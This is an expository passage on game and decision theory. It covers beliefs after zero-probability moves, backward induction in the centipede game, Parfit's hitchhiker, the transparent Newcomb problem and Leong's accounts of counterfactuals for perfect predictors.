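In the game above, the incumbent knows exactly which point in the game it has reached once the entrant comes in. In other games, a player can often tell that something unexpected has happened, but not exactly what. Suppose the entrant can enter well prepared or ill prepared, and the incumbent sees only that it has entered. The payoffs after a well-prepared entry are the same as before. After an ill-prepared entry, a fight gives the entrant −2 and the incumbent 2, while accommodation gives the entrant 0 and the incumbent 1.

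Let m be the incumbent's probability, after seeing entry, that the entrant is ill prepared. Fighting is worth 2m − (1 − m) = 3m − 1 and accommodating is worth 1, so the incumbent should fight if m is above 2/3. Subgame perfection does not help, because the incumbent cannot tell which kind of entry has happened, so no subgame begins at its move. The answer depends on m. If the entrant's strategy is to stay out, Bayes' rule gives:

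m = P(ill-prepared entry) / P(entry) = 0/0

Any value of m fits the entrant's strategy equally well. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, remarks that events of probability zero are critical in game theory, though they may seem to have little practical interest. Here, whether the entrant should stay out depends on what the incumbent would believe after an event that both are sure will not happen.

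In 1975, Selten made a second proposal, which assumed that players sometimes make mistakes. He gave every available move a small positive probability of happening by accident, as if the player's hand had trembled, then found the equilibria of this altered game and let those probabilities shrink to zero. An equilibrium of the original game passes if it is the limit of such equilibria for at least one choice of trembles. In the simple entry game, suppose the entrant comes in by accident 1% of the time. Accommodating is then better than fighting by 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, so the incumbent never fights on purpose. The same holds for any smaller probability above zero, so the threat to fight fails this test too.

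In the game with hidden preparation, the result depends on which mistake is more common. If the entrant mistakenly enters ill-prepared with probability 0.01 and well-prepared with probability 0.0001, then m is 0.01/0.0101, or about 0.99, and the incumbent fights. If the probabilities are reversed, m is about 0.01 and the incumbent accommodates.

In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson made the beliefs an explicit part of the solution. Their candidate solutions consist of a strategy for each player and a belief for every point where a player has to move without knowing everything that has happened. Each strategy must be the best one from each point onwards, given the belief held there. The beliefs must also be consistent, which one checks as follows:

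1. Take a sequence of strategies that give every move a positive probability and that get closer and closer to the proposed strategies.
2. Work out the beliefs by Bayes' rule at each step of the sequence, which is now always possible.
3. Check that these beliefs get closer and closer to the proposed ones.

This test, unlike Selten's, requires players to choose well only in the solution itself, not along the sequence. It still allows every value of m. For example, m = 0.7 results if the entrant makes the two mistakes with probabilities 0.7ε and 0.3ε, and ε shrinks to zero.

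This seems too permissive. An ill-prepared entrant does worse than a well-prepared one whatever the incumbent does, getting −2 instead of −1 after a fight and 0 instead of 1 otherwise. An incumbent who assumed that the entrant had entered on purpose would conclude that it was well prepared, and would accommodate it. The incumbent can believe that m is above 2/3 only if it thinks the entry was a mistake.

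A different repair is to start from conditional probabilities instead of deriving them by division. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi gave rules for this in the 1950s, and Roger Myerson used such conditional probability systems in game theory in 1986. Halpern sets out the rules, where U, X and V are events:

P(U | U) = 1

P(V₁ or V₂ | U) = P(V₁ | U) + P(V₂ | U), if V₁ and V₂ cannot both happen

P(V | U) = P(V | X) × P(X | U), if V is a part of X and X is a part of U

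The third rule is the usual formula for conditioning, written without division. In the entry game, let U be everything that could happen, X entry, and V ill-prepared entry. If entry has probability zero, the rule reduces to 0 = m × 0, which is true for every value of m, the probability that an entrant is ill-prepared. The incumbent can therefore be certain that nobody will enter and still have a definite belief about what kind of entrant it would face if somebody did. Philosophers use closely related functions named after Karl Popper. *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016) explains that in these functions an ordinary probability is a probability conditional on a tautology.

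Halpern compares this approach with two others. In the first, an agent has a ranked list of probability distributions and moves to the next one when she observes something that the current one gives probability zero. In the second, she gives surprising events infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. He shows that the list and the infinitesimals lead to the same preferences between bets when there are finitely many possibilities.

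All of these methods would also let an EDT agent evaluate an act she is certain she will not choose. But they don't determine which conditional beliefs she should have. A pedestrian who is certain she will wait could satisfy all three of Rényi's rules while believing that she would be safe if she stepped in front of the car.

### Rationality after a surprising move

The same gap is behind a long dispute about backward induction. Robert Rosenthal's 1981 centipede game has become the standard example. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) gives a family of such games, and the three-move version is enough here. Ann and Bob take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue.

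| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at the first move | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at the second move | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at the third move | 4 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 6 |

By backward induction, Ann would stop at the third move, where she gets 4 instead of 3. Bob would therefore stop at the second, where he gets 4 instead of 3. So Ann stops at the first move and gets 2 instead of 1. Both players would have been better off if the game had reached the third move.

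People dispute the part of the argument about Bob. He moves only if Ann has continued, but the argument goes on to conclude that a rational Ann would not continue. What should he then expect her to do at the third move? If he thinks she will continue again with probability c, continuing is worth 6c + 3(1 − c) to him, which is more than 4 when c is above 1/3. So continuing can be worth the risk even if he is far from sure that she is irrational.

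Suppose Bob does conclude that Ann is irrational, and continues. If Ann can foresee this, her continuing at the first move was sensible, because it gets her 4 instead of the 2 she would get by stopping. But then Bob has no reason to think her irrational. He should expect her to stop at the third move, so he should stop at the second and take his 4. Ann then gets only 1, and continuing was a mistake.

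A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. In *Epistemic Game Theory*, Pacuit and Roy (2012) discuss a similar game and give Bob two explanations for a surprising first move by Ann. She may have made a mistake, or she may doubt Bob's rationality or be unsure what he expects of her. Either way, they point out, the players' rationality is not common knowledge.

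### Aumann's theorem and the objections to it

Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that if rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, play reaches the backward induction outcome. The theorem needs some restriction on ties so that backward induction gives a single answer. For Aumann, a player is rational at a point if she does not know of another strategy that would give her more from there on. The theorem assumes that players are rational in this sense at every point, even those they know play will not reach, which Aumann calls substantive rationality.

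In the centipede game, it is then common knowledge from the start that Ann would stop at the third move. Bob knows this, so he would stop at the second move, and since Ann knows that too, she stops at the first. Balkenborg and Winter show that a weaker assumption is enough for this argument. Each player has to know only that the players are rational at later points, not that they were rational at earlier ones. Bob therefore has to know only that Ann would take 4 over 3, and can leave open whether her first move was sensible.

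Ken Binmore, who had questioned backward induction in 1987, says in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that he believes it is now generally accepted that rational players would not necessarily follow their backward induction strategies after somebody had deviated from them. In *Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, Philip Reny (1992) imagines a book called "Theory of Games" that anybody could consult for a rational decision, and asks whether it could ever recommend anything other than backward induction. If the book's advice to Ann is to stop at once, it still needs a page for Bob, which he will read only if Ann has ignored hers.

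In a later paper, *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, Reny (1995) argues from a particular game that common belief in rationality at the start is not enough, because if the players can lose that belief during play, it can be rational to depart from subgame perfection. He then shows that rationality cannot be common belief throughout every possible play of the game. So at some points the players would have to give up part of what they believed at the start, and the starting assumptions don't determine which part.

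Aumann considers the objection unsound, and in 1998 he gave a proof for the centipede game that avoids it. The proof assumes only common knowledge of material rationality, where material rationality means that players choose rationally at the points that play actually reaches. The latest point that play could reach under this assumption cannot be the third move, because Bob would know at the second move that the game was about to end with 3 for him, and he would have taken 4. It cannot be the second move either, because Ann would know at the first that she was about to get 1, and she would have taken 2. So the game ends at the first move. The proof does not depend on what the players would do at points they do not reach. Aumann notes, however, that material rationality does not lead to backward induction in every game.

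Even this argument depends on when a player's knowledge is assessed. Aumann describes a version of the three-move game in which Ann continues, Bob continues, and Ann then stops. At the start, Bob cannot rule out that Ann will stop at once but would have continued at the third move. In that case, continuing would be the better plan for him from the second move on, so he does not yet know that he could improve his strategy. Once Ann has continued, he does know this, and he should stop. If one judges Bob by what he knows at the start, he counts as rational and the theorem fails. Aumann therefore judges players by what they know when they choose.

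The 1998 proof shows that if rationality is common knowledge in this game, Ann cannot continue at her first move. It doesn't establish what Bob should think if she continues anyway. Binmore and Reny were asking about that case, and Ann also has to form a view of it before she can be sure that stopping is better.

### How the answer depends on the word "if"

In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern recalls a round table at a 1998 conference where Aumann stated his theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction, while the philosopher Robert Stalnaker maintained that it does not. Halpern set out to show how both could be right.

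Pacuit and Roy present the counterexample with another three-move game.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at the first move | 2 | 2 |
| Bob stops at the second move | 1 | 1 |
| Ann stops at the third move | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 3 |

In this game, players who follow backward induction all continue and get 3 each. In the counterexample, Ann stops at the first move. She knows that Bob would stop at the second, so she gets 2 by stopping and would get only 1 by continuing. Bob knows that Ann would continue at the third move if play got that far. Why would he stop and accept 1 when he could get 3 by continuing?

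At the start he is sure that Ann will stop at once. If she continued, he would realize he had been wrong about her and think she might stop at the third move, leaving him with nothing, so he would reasonably stop. Each player's move would therefore be rational at every point, given what that player would believe there. This is common knowledge, yet they end up with 2 each.

Aumann and Stalnaker both call a player substantively rational when she would be rational at every point if play were to reach it. Halpern traces their disagreement to the meaning of that "if". On Aumann's reading, Bob's plan must be good given what he knows at the start. Bob knows that Ann would continue at the third move, so planning to stop is irrational. On Stalnaker's reading, the plan must be good given what Bob would believe at the second move.

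Halpern's model has a function that takes the actual situation and a point in the game, and picks out the closest situation in which play reaches that point. As Pacuit and Roy set it out, the function satisfies three conditions:

1. Play does reach the point in the situation it picks.
2. If play reaches the point anyway, it picks the actual situation.
3. What the players would do from that point on stays the same.

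Stalnaker's counterexample works under these conditions, but adding a fourth restores Aumann's conclusion. The fourth condition is that supposing play has reached a point never makes a player consider possible a later course of play that she had already ruled out. Bob violates this condition in the counterexample. At the start he rules out Ann stopping at the third move, but if he supposes play has reached the second move, he considers it possible.

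The fourth condition is plausible if a surprising move is an accidental slip, as in Selten's trembles, because one slip is no reason to expect another. It is much less plausible if the move might reveal something about the player. Most people who were certain how a friend would behave, and turned out to be wrong, would be less certain what the friend would do next.

### What to keep and what to give up

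The economist Giacomo Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a reason for judging a choice by the agent's own beliefs about what would happen. If the labels on the hot and cold taps are swapped, someone who needs hot water would get it by turning the tap marked "cold". But she has no way of knowing this, and nobody would call her irrational for trying the one marked "hot". This favours Stalnaker's reading, because Bob's move has to make sense given his beliefs when he makes it.

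We still have to explain where those beliefs come from. Bonanno points out that when we suppose a rational player had chosen differently, we must either keep her beliefs and accept that the new choice is not rational, or keep her rational and change her beliefs. This is the same problem as Goodman's unlit match, with beliefs and rationality in place of oxygen and dryness.

Bonanno retells a comic strip in which a father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because many of his friends are level-headed and afraid of heights, and it is more likely that the bridge is on fire than that they all went mad at once. The father wants to keep the bridge as it is and change the friends, and the son does the opposite. According to Bonanno, the principles of rational belief revision require a person's beliefs to be coherent under each supposition,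 but generally don't dictate what those beliefs are. Bob's beliefs could therefore be coherent whether he decides that Ann is foolish or that she has a plan.

Pacuit and Roy report a further proposal that had become the dominant view by 2012. It replaces common knowledge of rationality with common strong belief in rationality. A person holds a strong belief until she learns something that contradicts it. In the centipede game, if Ann continued, this would not contradict her rationality, because she may have expected Bob to continue as well. Bob would therefore still believe that she is rational. He would expect her to take 4 at the third move, so he would stop. Ann foresees this and stops at once. In Stalnaker's game, Ann may have continued because she hoped for 3. Bob then expects her to continue again, so he continues too, and they both get 3.

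Strong belief leads to the backward induction outcome in both games, and it gives Bob a reason for what he thinks at the second move. But it is an extra assumption about how he handles surprises. He has to prefer any explanation on which Ann is rational, even one on which she has badly misjudged him, to the simpler explanation that she made a mistake. This seems right if Ann is careful, but Bob would have good reason to drop the assumption if she were tired or had never seen the game before.

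### The hidden card

In these games, a player's belief about an unreached point affects what she does. How she would have acted in a situation that did not arise can also affect what others believe about her now. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with a card game. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal probability, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is, so she wants p to be as low as possible. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high.

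Bob does best by being honest. If he thinks the card is high with probability q and reports p, his expected loss is (1 − q)p² + q(1 − p)², which is smallest when p = q. He is in the next room and cannot see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks. They play only once, so she has no reputation to protect.

Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says p = 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best possible result. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will know that her card isn't low whenever she doesn't show it. Her losses under each policy are as follows, assuming Bob has worked out which one she follows.

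| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show only low cards | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show only high cards | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show every card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show a card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

If Alice never shows a card, Bob learns nothing from her silence and says p = 1/2, so she loses 25 cents whichever card she has. Under each of the other policies, he can always tell which card she has. If she shows a low card with probability r and never shows a high one, then when she stays silent the card is high with probability 1/(2 − r). Her average loss is 1/(2(2 − r)) dollars, which rises from 25 cents to 50 as r goes from 0 to 1. Bob's stated probability always averages 1/2 over the two cards, and because Alice's loss is the square of that probability, her average loss is lowest when he states the same probability for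 both cards.

A CDT agent with a low card assumes her choice can't change how Bob interprets silence. Showing the card costs nothing and hiding it costs p², so she shows it. An EDT agent has conditioned on having the low card, and showing it is certain to cost nothing, so she shows it too. Bob can predict this, so both agents lose a dollar whenever they draw a high card. A UDT agent, or an FDT agent who ranks policies, follows the policy with the lowest average loss, so she keeps the low card hidden and loses 25 cents.

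The tests that reject the incumbent's threat also rule out never showing a card as an equilibrium. With a low card, Alice would gain 25 cents by showing it, just as an incumbent facing an entrant would gain 2 by accommodating. Showing every card can be an equilibrium, but only if Bob would take silence to mean a high card. Silence has probability zero under that policy, so his belief has to come from something like trembles in which Alice forgets to show high cards far more often than low ones. Both Alice and the incumbent would like to commit in advance, and Demski and Garrabrant say that Alice would want to do so visibly before the game begins.

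The argument for secrecy depends heavily on the assumption that Bob understands Alice. If he said p = 1/2 after any silence, whatever she was like, she should show low cards and hide high ones, for an average loss of 12.5 cents. But when he does understand her, he interprets her silence based on what she would do with each card. If she would show a low card, he can infer from her silence that she has a high one.

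When the incumbent's threat works, the incumbent never has to fight, but Alice gives up 25 cents every time she draws a low card, in return for saving 75 cents when she draws a high one. When she sees a low card, she already knows that she won't save the 75 cents in this game. Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging, in which somebody asks for a payment after a coin toss.

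## Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent box

Alice's plan for a low card affects what she loses on a high one, because Bob can work out how she thinks. Parfit (1984) describes a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines that his car has broken down in a desert and that he has stopped the only other driver there. He offers this stranger a large reward to take him home, but he cannot pay until they arrive. In the example, he never does what he believes will be worse for him, and he cannot lie convincingly. Paying once he is home would make him worse off, so he knows that he would break his promise. The stranger can tell, and leaves him in the desert.

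Parfit argues that nobody can decide to do something he knows he will not do. The traveller knows he will not keep his promise once he is home, so he can't honestly decide in the desert to keep it, even though that decision would get him home.

Later versions put the traveller's life at stake. In Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, she is dying of thirst, and the driver has spent his life studying facial expressions. He will take her into town only if she can honestly say that she will then give him $1,000 from a cash machine. Yudkowsky and Soares make the driver 99% accurate and count her death as a loss of $1,000,000. In the strictest version, he is a perfect predictor, meaning he is never wrong about her choice, and he rescues her if and only if she would pay him once she was in town. The question is whether she should pay when she is at the cash machine and he has no way to make her.

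The transparent Newcomb problem raises the same question with boxes. Box A holds $1,000, as before, but the agent can also see into box B. A perfect predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she would take that box alone on seeing it full. She sees the million, and the question is whether she should leave the $1,000 behind.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems are equivalent. In each, the agent gets something worth $1,000,000 only if someone predicts that she will give up $1,000 afterwards. Many people would nevertheless pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because people picture death in the desert in one case and the money in the other, or because cheating a rescuer feels immoral. Arbital's version makes both the driver and the traveller selfish, to try to keep morality out of the problem, and the question is whether the traveller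 would still survive.

### What the predictor has to predict

The words "on seeing it full" are essential to the box problem. Suppose the rule omitted them and the predictor filled box B if the agent would take only box B. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* considers an agent who would take both boxes if box B were full and only box B if it were empty. The prediction about her is wrong whether the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty. The table compares the two rules for each of the agent's four policies.

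| If B is full, she takes | If B is empty, she takes | B under the simple rule | B under the full rule | Her payoff under the full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only B | Only B | Full | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Only B | Both | Full or empty | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Both | Only B | Neither works | Empty | $0 |
| Both | Both | Empty | Empty | $1,000 |

The simple rule also doesn't determine what happens to an agent who takes only box B when it is full and both boxes when it is empty, because the predictor would be right in either case.

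Making the predictor less accurate does not solve this. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the contrary agent in the third row would also falsify a claim of 99% accuracy. The trouble comes from a loop in which her act depends on what she sees, what she sees depends on the prediction, and under the simple rule the prediction depends on her act. A causal graph cannot contain such a loop. The philosopher Christopher Meacham avoided it by banning contrary policies. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to make the prediction depend on the agent's policy instead of her act. The full rule does this, because it concerns only what her policy assigns to a full box. The driver in the hitchhiker case needs no such correction, since the hitchhiker can pay him only in town.

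### An act that the problem rules out

The full rule gives the predictor something definite to predict, but it leaves a puzzle about the agent. Suppose that a hitchhiker who never pays is in town. This contradicts the problem, because the driver is never wrong and so did not bring her, and she has no other way to get there. In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, a 2018 LessWrong post, Chris Leong points out that anything follows from a contradiction. One could prove that this hitchhiker is $1,000 better off for refusing to pay and also that she is $1,000 worse off, so the supposition is no use for judging whether she is rational.

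Similarly, an agent who sees the million in box B can deduce that she will take only that box, because the predictor must have expected her to and is never wrong. Asking what she should do then seems pointless, because only one act is compatible with the problem statement.

Arbital describes how an agent could profit from this kind of deduction. Suppose she has until the evening to choose, and resolves to take only box B if the stock market ends the day higher and both boxes otherwise. If she sees in the morning that box B is full, and is sure she will stick to her plan, she has excellent evidence that the market will rise and can buy shares.

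Whether a hitchhiker can reach town depends on whether he would pay once there, because the rules of the problem exclude anyone who would refuse. This differs from an unreached move in a game, which the rules allow even if no sensible player would make it. In the entry game, for example, a firm can enter a market where the incumbent would fight, even though doing so would be unwise.

Neither of the usual ways of supposing an act handles this case well. An agent who conditions on seeing the full box gives two-boxing a probability of zero, so she cannot also condition on two-boxing. If she instead intervenes on her act, she calculates a payoff of $1,001,000 for two-boxing, but only by imagining that a predictor who is never wrong has made a mistake.

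Some readers conclude that a perfect predictor leaves the agent with no choice. Leong responds by asking whether the agent made the best choice, which is a sensible question even if that choice was already determined. But to answer it, we have to compare the agent's choice with an alternative that makes sense.

### A predictor who is almost never wrong

The easiest fix is to let the predictor make occasional mistakes. In Leong's example, the driver draws a number from 1 to 10,000. If he draws 1, he rescues the hitchhiker whatever she would do, and otherwise he predicts perfectly. A hitchhiker who never pays could now be in town. Even if the driver drew 120, we can imagine that he drew 1 and ask how she would have behaved. Arbital also uses a fallible predictor, because a perfect one would distract readers with the problem of conditioning on something they can see is impossible.

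With a fallible predictor, all four decision theories give an answer. Yudkowsky and Soares work through the transparent boxes with a predictor that is 99% accurate. CDT and EDT agents both take it as given that box B is full. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,001,000 and taking only box B is worth $1,000,000, so they take both. The predictor foresees this and nearly always leaves box B empty for them. For the same reason, both agents would refuse to pay the driver, so he leaves them in the desert.

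An FDT agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure returned each answer for a full box. Let q be the probability that she takes both boxes when box B is empty. Her expected payoffs are:

One-boxing when full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

Two-boxing when full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

She has no reason to leave $1,000 beside an empty box, so q is 1. The totals are then $990,010 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so she takes one. A UDT agent gets the same totals by comparing policies and also takes one box. Both agents also pay the driver. If he predicts payers and non-payers equally accurately, a policy of paying is better whenever his accuracy is above about 50.03%.

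But Leong rejects the repair because an agent might reasonably treat a perfect predictor differently from an almost perfect one. According to the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, Nozick himself defended one-boxing with an infallible predictor and two-boxing otherwise. An EDT agent's choice changes just as abruptly in the transparent problem. If she is certain that the predictor is perfect and that the box is full, two-boxing has probability zero, so she leaves it out of the comparison and takes one box. If the predictor might err even once in a trillion cases, and she is not already certain of her own choice, she can consider two-boxing and prefers it, so shrinking the error rate does not lead to her answer for a perfect predictor.

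The agent's choice also depends on which part of the problem we make slightly doubtful. When Arbital's EDT agent imagines taking both boxes, she concludes that the predictor has made a mistake, not that she has misperceived what is in the box. Suppose instead that the predictor errs once in a million cases, and that an empty box looks full to her equally often. If she takes both boxes after seeing what looks like a million dollars, the two explanations are about equally likely. Two-boxing is then worth about $501,000, while one-boxing is worth almost exactly $1,000,000, so she takes one box. She would take both only if she thought the predictor was at least about a thousand times as likely to err as her eyesight. The incumbent facing an unexpected entrant had the same difficulty in deciding which assumption to doubt.

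### An input instead of a situation

Leong keeps the driver perfect and changes what he predicts. Instead of asking what the hitchhiker would do in town, he asks what her decision procedure would return if it received an input that represents being in town. The construction has four steps:

1. Describe the possible stages of the story without specifying how the hitchhiker decides. She is in the desert at the start, and later she is either in town or still in the desert.
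2. List what she would observe at each stage. The rules of the problem count as observations, as if an oracle had told her about them.
3. Number the stages 1, 2 and 3, and assume that she converts her observations into one of these numbers. If she observes the town, she gets 2.
4. Treat her decision procedure as a function that returns an act for each number.

The procedure "never pay" returns "don't pay" for the number 2. This is consistent because 2 is only a label, and a contradiction arises only if we put this hitchhiker in the town that the label represents. Leong defines what the hitchhiker would do in town as whatever her procedure returns for 2, and the driver is perfect if he always predicts that output correctly. The label has a clear meaning because a hitchhiker who pays can be in town.

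This works for any actual person or machine, since each must respond to an input somehow, even if only by crashing. It also explains how someone can sincerely vow not to pay in a town she will never reach, because the vow describes how she would respond to certain observations. If she did make those observations, she might decide that she had misunderstood the driver, which is a good reason to include the rules of the problem in the input. A hitchhiker might pay a driver she thought was fallible and refuse to pay one she thought was perfect, so the prediction has to take into account what she believes about the driver.

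The construction doesn't determine whether she should pay. When given the number 2, a CDT agent's procedure returns "don't pay", and a UDT agent's returns "pay". Leong added a note to the post saying that UDT already used something very similar. Its policies also cover inputs that the agent could never receive without contradiction.

Leong had called it meaningless to ask what someone would do in an impossible situation. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, disagreed. He argued that an impossible situation can contain people, that we can work out how they would think, and that they may be unable to tell that their situation is impossible. Someone who always assumes that her situation is possible will therefore sometimes be wrong, and her error can have real consequences if a predictor in a possible situation is predicting what she would do in an impossible one. The driver in the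 desert imagines the hitchhiker in town, where she believes that he has already rescued her and that she can refuse to pay without consequence. The imagined hitchhiker is wrong about having been rescued, and because the real hitchhiker would reason the same way, the driver leaves her behind.

Leong replied that all contradictory situations are logically equivalent. An agent who responded to the situations themselves would therefore have to respond to all of them in the same way, but she can respond differently to different descriptions. He also accepted that "meaningless" might be too strong. By then they disagreed mostly about wording, since both thought that the driver's question had an answer and that the hitchhiker's fate depended on that answer.

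Nesov's own method is to remove the hitchhiker from the story wherever she or an exact model of her appears, and leave blanks. She loses $1,000 if we fill every blank with "pay", and her life if we fill every blank with "refuse". Neither version is contradictory, because the story no longer contains a procedure that returns a different answer. A perfect predictor is an easy case because the model in the driver's head is another blank. The hard part is deciding what else should be blank. If the hitchhiker's answer is "no", a scrap of paper with "no" written on it matches her output, but changing her answer shouldn't change the paper.

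### Which assumption to give up

*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* made the prediction well defined, but a person looking at a full box still knows enough to rule out all but one act. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), Leong proposed that when a problem statement allows only one act, the person should forget enough of the information in it to leave at least two consistent alternatives, and then compare them.

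For the transparent boxes, Leong erases the agent's decision, and with it the fact that box B is full. This leaves an agent who sees that box B is full, takes it alone and gets $1,000,000, and an agent who sees that it is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The first does better, so Leong endorses one-boxing. Both alternatives are consistent, and neither requires imagining that a procedure returns something it does not return. He still needs his account of inputs, because the predictor has to know what the two-boxer would do if she saw a full box, which she never will.

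In his second 2019 post on the subject, *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, Leong lists three assumptions that a two-boxer cannot satisfy together: the agent sees the million, the million is there only if the predictor expects her to one-box, and the predictor is perfect. Erasing any one of them removes the contradiction, but the payoffs, and therefore the answer, depend on which one is erased.

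| Assumption given up | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees a full box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| The million depends on the prediction | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The predictor is perfect | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The last two rows keep the full box in place and give a CDT agent's answer. A two-boxer could therefore use the erasure method without changing her mind. To justify one-boxing, one has to argue that the predictor's rule and accuracy hold in every alternative but that the sight of the million does not. Leong says that people usually read the problem this way, but he attributes this to social convention, not mathematics. That fairly describes how people treat an ambiguous puzzle, but it would not persuade anyone who reads the puzzle differently.

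### You, or a simulation of you

By the time of this second post, Leong also thought "erasing" was misleading, because people usually weaken the statement that the agent sees a full box instead of dropping it. The weaker statement is that either she or a simulation of her sees one. For example, the predictor might simulate the agent seeing a full box, and leave the real box empty if the simulated agent takes both boxes. The problem is then consistent even for a two-boxer, because "you see a full box" is true of her simulation.

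One commenter wrote a short program to show that two-boxing was a consistent outcome, and asked which part of it Leong disputed. Leong answered that a valid proof can have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false. He said the problem had not yet been formalised, so the commenter had to justify this way of formalising it. The usual statement is that you see a full box, not that you or a simulation of you sees one, and on the literal wording you must take one box. Leong also accepted the commenter's reading but thought it needed an argument. The commenter then agreed that Leong was trying to justify what people already did, and that the two of them had no real disagreement.

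The program and the literal reading are compatible. A two-boxer can take part in the game, as the commenter said, but she will find box B empty, whereas the literal puzzle is about someone who finds it full.

Some people go further and say the agent might herself be the simulation. This could change a CDT agent's choice, because if she is the simulation, her act causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty. Suppose she cares how much money the real agent gets and takes the real agent's choice as fixed. One-boxing then gains about $1,000,000 if she is simulated and loses $1,000 if she is real, so she should take one box if she thinks the chance that she is simulated is more than about one in a thousand.

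Leong rejects the assumption behind this argument. A predictor may need to copy only the part of someone's mind that deals with decision problems, and might not need a simulation at all if more general reasoning is enough. Something could make all the same choices as the agent without being her, and could even have the opposite preferences. Another commenter objects that there is no sharp line between a person and a simulation of her, so a decision theory cannot have a separate rule for each. Leong allows that some simulations might count as the same person, but denies that they all do. The driver, for example, reads the hitchhiker's face, and we need not suppose that his mind contains a second hitchhiker who wonders whether the town is real.

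### Choosing a policy

Leong's erasure method has trouble when one choice leads to another. In his example, someone who takes one box then chooses between $1,000 and $2,000, and someone who takes both then chooses between nothing and $10 million. If we erase everything about how the agent decides, we no longer know what she would choose next, so neither first choice has a definite value. Leong solves this by comparing policies that cover all three choices. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million.

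Comparing policies also removes the contradiction from the original problem. "Take both boxes if box B is full" is a coherent policy, and an agent who has it finds the box empty, so nobody needs to suppose that she finds it full. With a perfect predictor, the best policies are the two that take only box B when it is full, and both are worth $1,000,000. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the one that takes both boxes when box B is empty is worth $10 more than the other.

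MacDermott and colleagues explain that the agent must stop conditioning on what she sees, as well as choose a policy. If she has already conditioned on the full box, a policy of two-boxing still looks $1,000 better. They also show that an agent using an updateless version of CDT would take one box, because her policy is an ordinary cause of the prediction. One-boxing in this problem therefore doesn't require the logical dependence that distinguishes FDT from CDT.

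Sources differ on whether an agent who uses logical dependence but does update takes one box or both. MacDermott and colleagues define such a theory and find that an agent following it takes both. Arbital reports that an agent following timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, takes one box even without the updateless feature. As with Goodman's match, the result depends on which facts the agent keeps. In the theory that MacDermott and colleagues define, she keeps the box full while she supposes that her procedure returns "take both". In timeless decision theory, she learns from the full box what the actual world is like, then supposes a different output and concludes that the box would have been empty.

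### Whether it is rational to pay

A policy of paying saves the hitchhiker's life, but it may not be rational for her to pay once she is safe. David Lewis, a causal decision theorist, defended two-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb problem in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), insisting that he would be $1,000 poorer if he took only one box. With transparent boxes, the agent can see that this is true. Evidential decision theorists can no longer use the one-boxers' wealth as an argument against causal decision theory, because an agent who follows evidential decision theory does just as badly here. According to Arbital, this makes the problem significant, because many people had assumed that every problem of this kind would favour one theory or the other.

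Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT and EDT agents would both commit to one-boxing if they knew in advance that they would face the transparent boxes. They argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had made that commitment. They add that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold so that she could not see whether box B was full, assuming that the predictor then considers what she would do blindfolded. It is odd for a rational agent to pay to avoid free information. Their main argument is that FDT agents end up with more money. They recognise that it feels possible to see the million and take both boxes anyway, but 99 out of 100 people inclined to do so will find box B empty. Critics find it absurd to leave the $1,000 once the million is visible.

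Parfit had already argued that an act can be irrational even when it comes from a commitment or disposition that is rational to have. He imagines that a robber threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens his safe. If he opens it, the robber will probably kill the whole family anyway so that they cannot identify him. Parfit takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer affect him. It was rational to take the drug, and it would be irrational to end its effects while the robber is still there, but what he does under its influence is still irrational.

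One difference between the robbery and the desert helps Yudkowsky and Soares. The robber gives up because Parfit has become impossible to threaten, and some of the crazy things Parfit might do, such as hurting his children, would help no one. The driver cares only about being paid, and rescues the hitchhiker only because she will pay. Her payment is therefore more than a side effect of a useful disposition. But someone who accepts Parfit's argument can still say that she was lucky to be the sort of person who pays, and that she wasted $1,000 when she paid at the cash machine.

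## An oracle announces the result of your bet

An agent who sees the million dollars in a transparent box learns what somebody predicted about her. An oracle is a perfect predictor who says his prediction aloud, and the agent must then work out what it implies about the option she is going to reject. Arntzenius (2007) gives a baseball example in *No Regrets*. The New York Yankees win 90% of their games against the Boston Red Sox, and Mary must choose one of two bets on one of these games.

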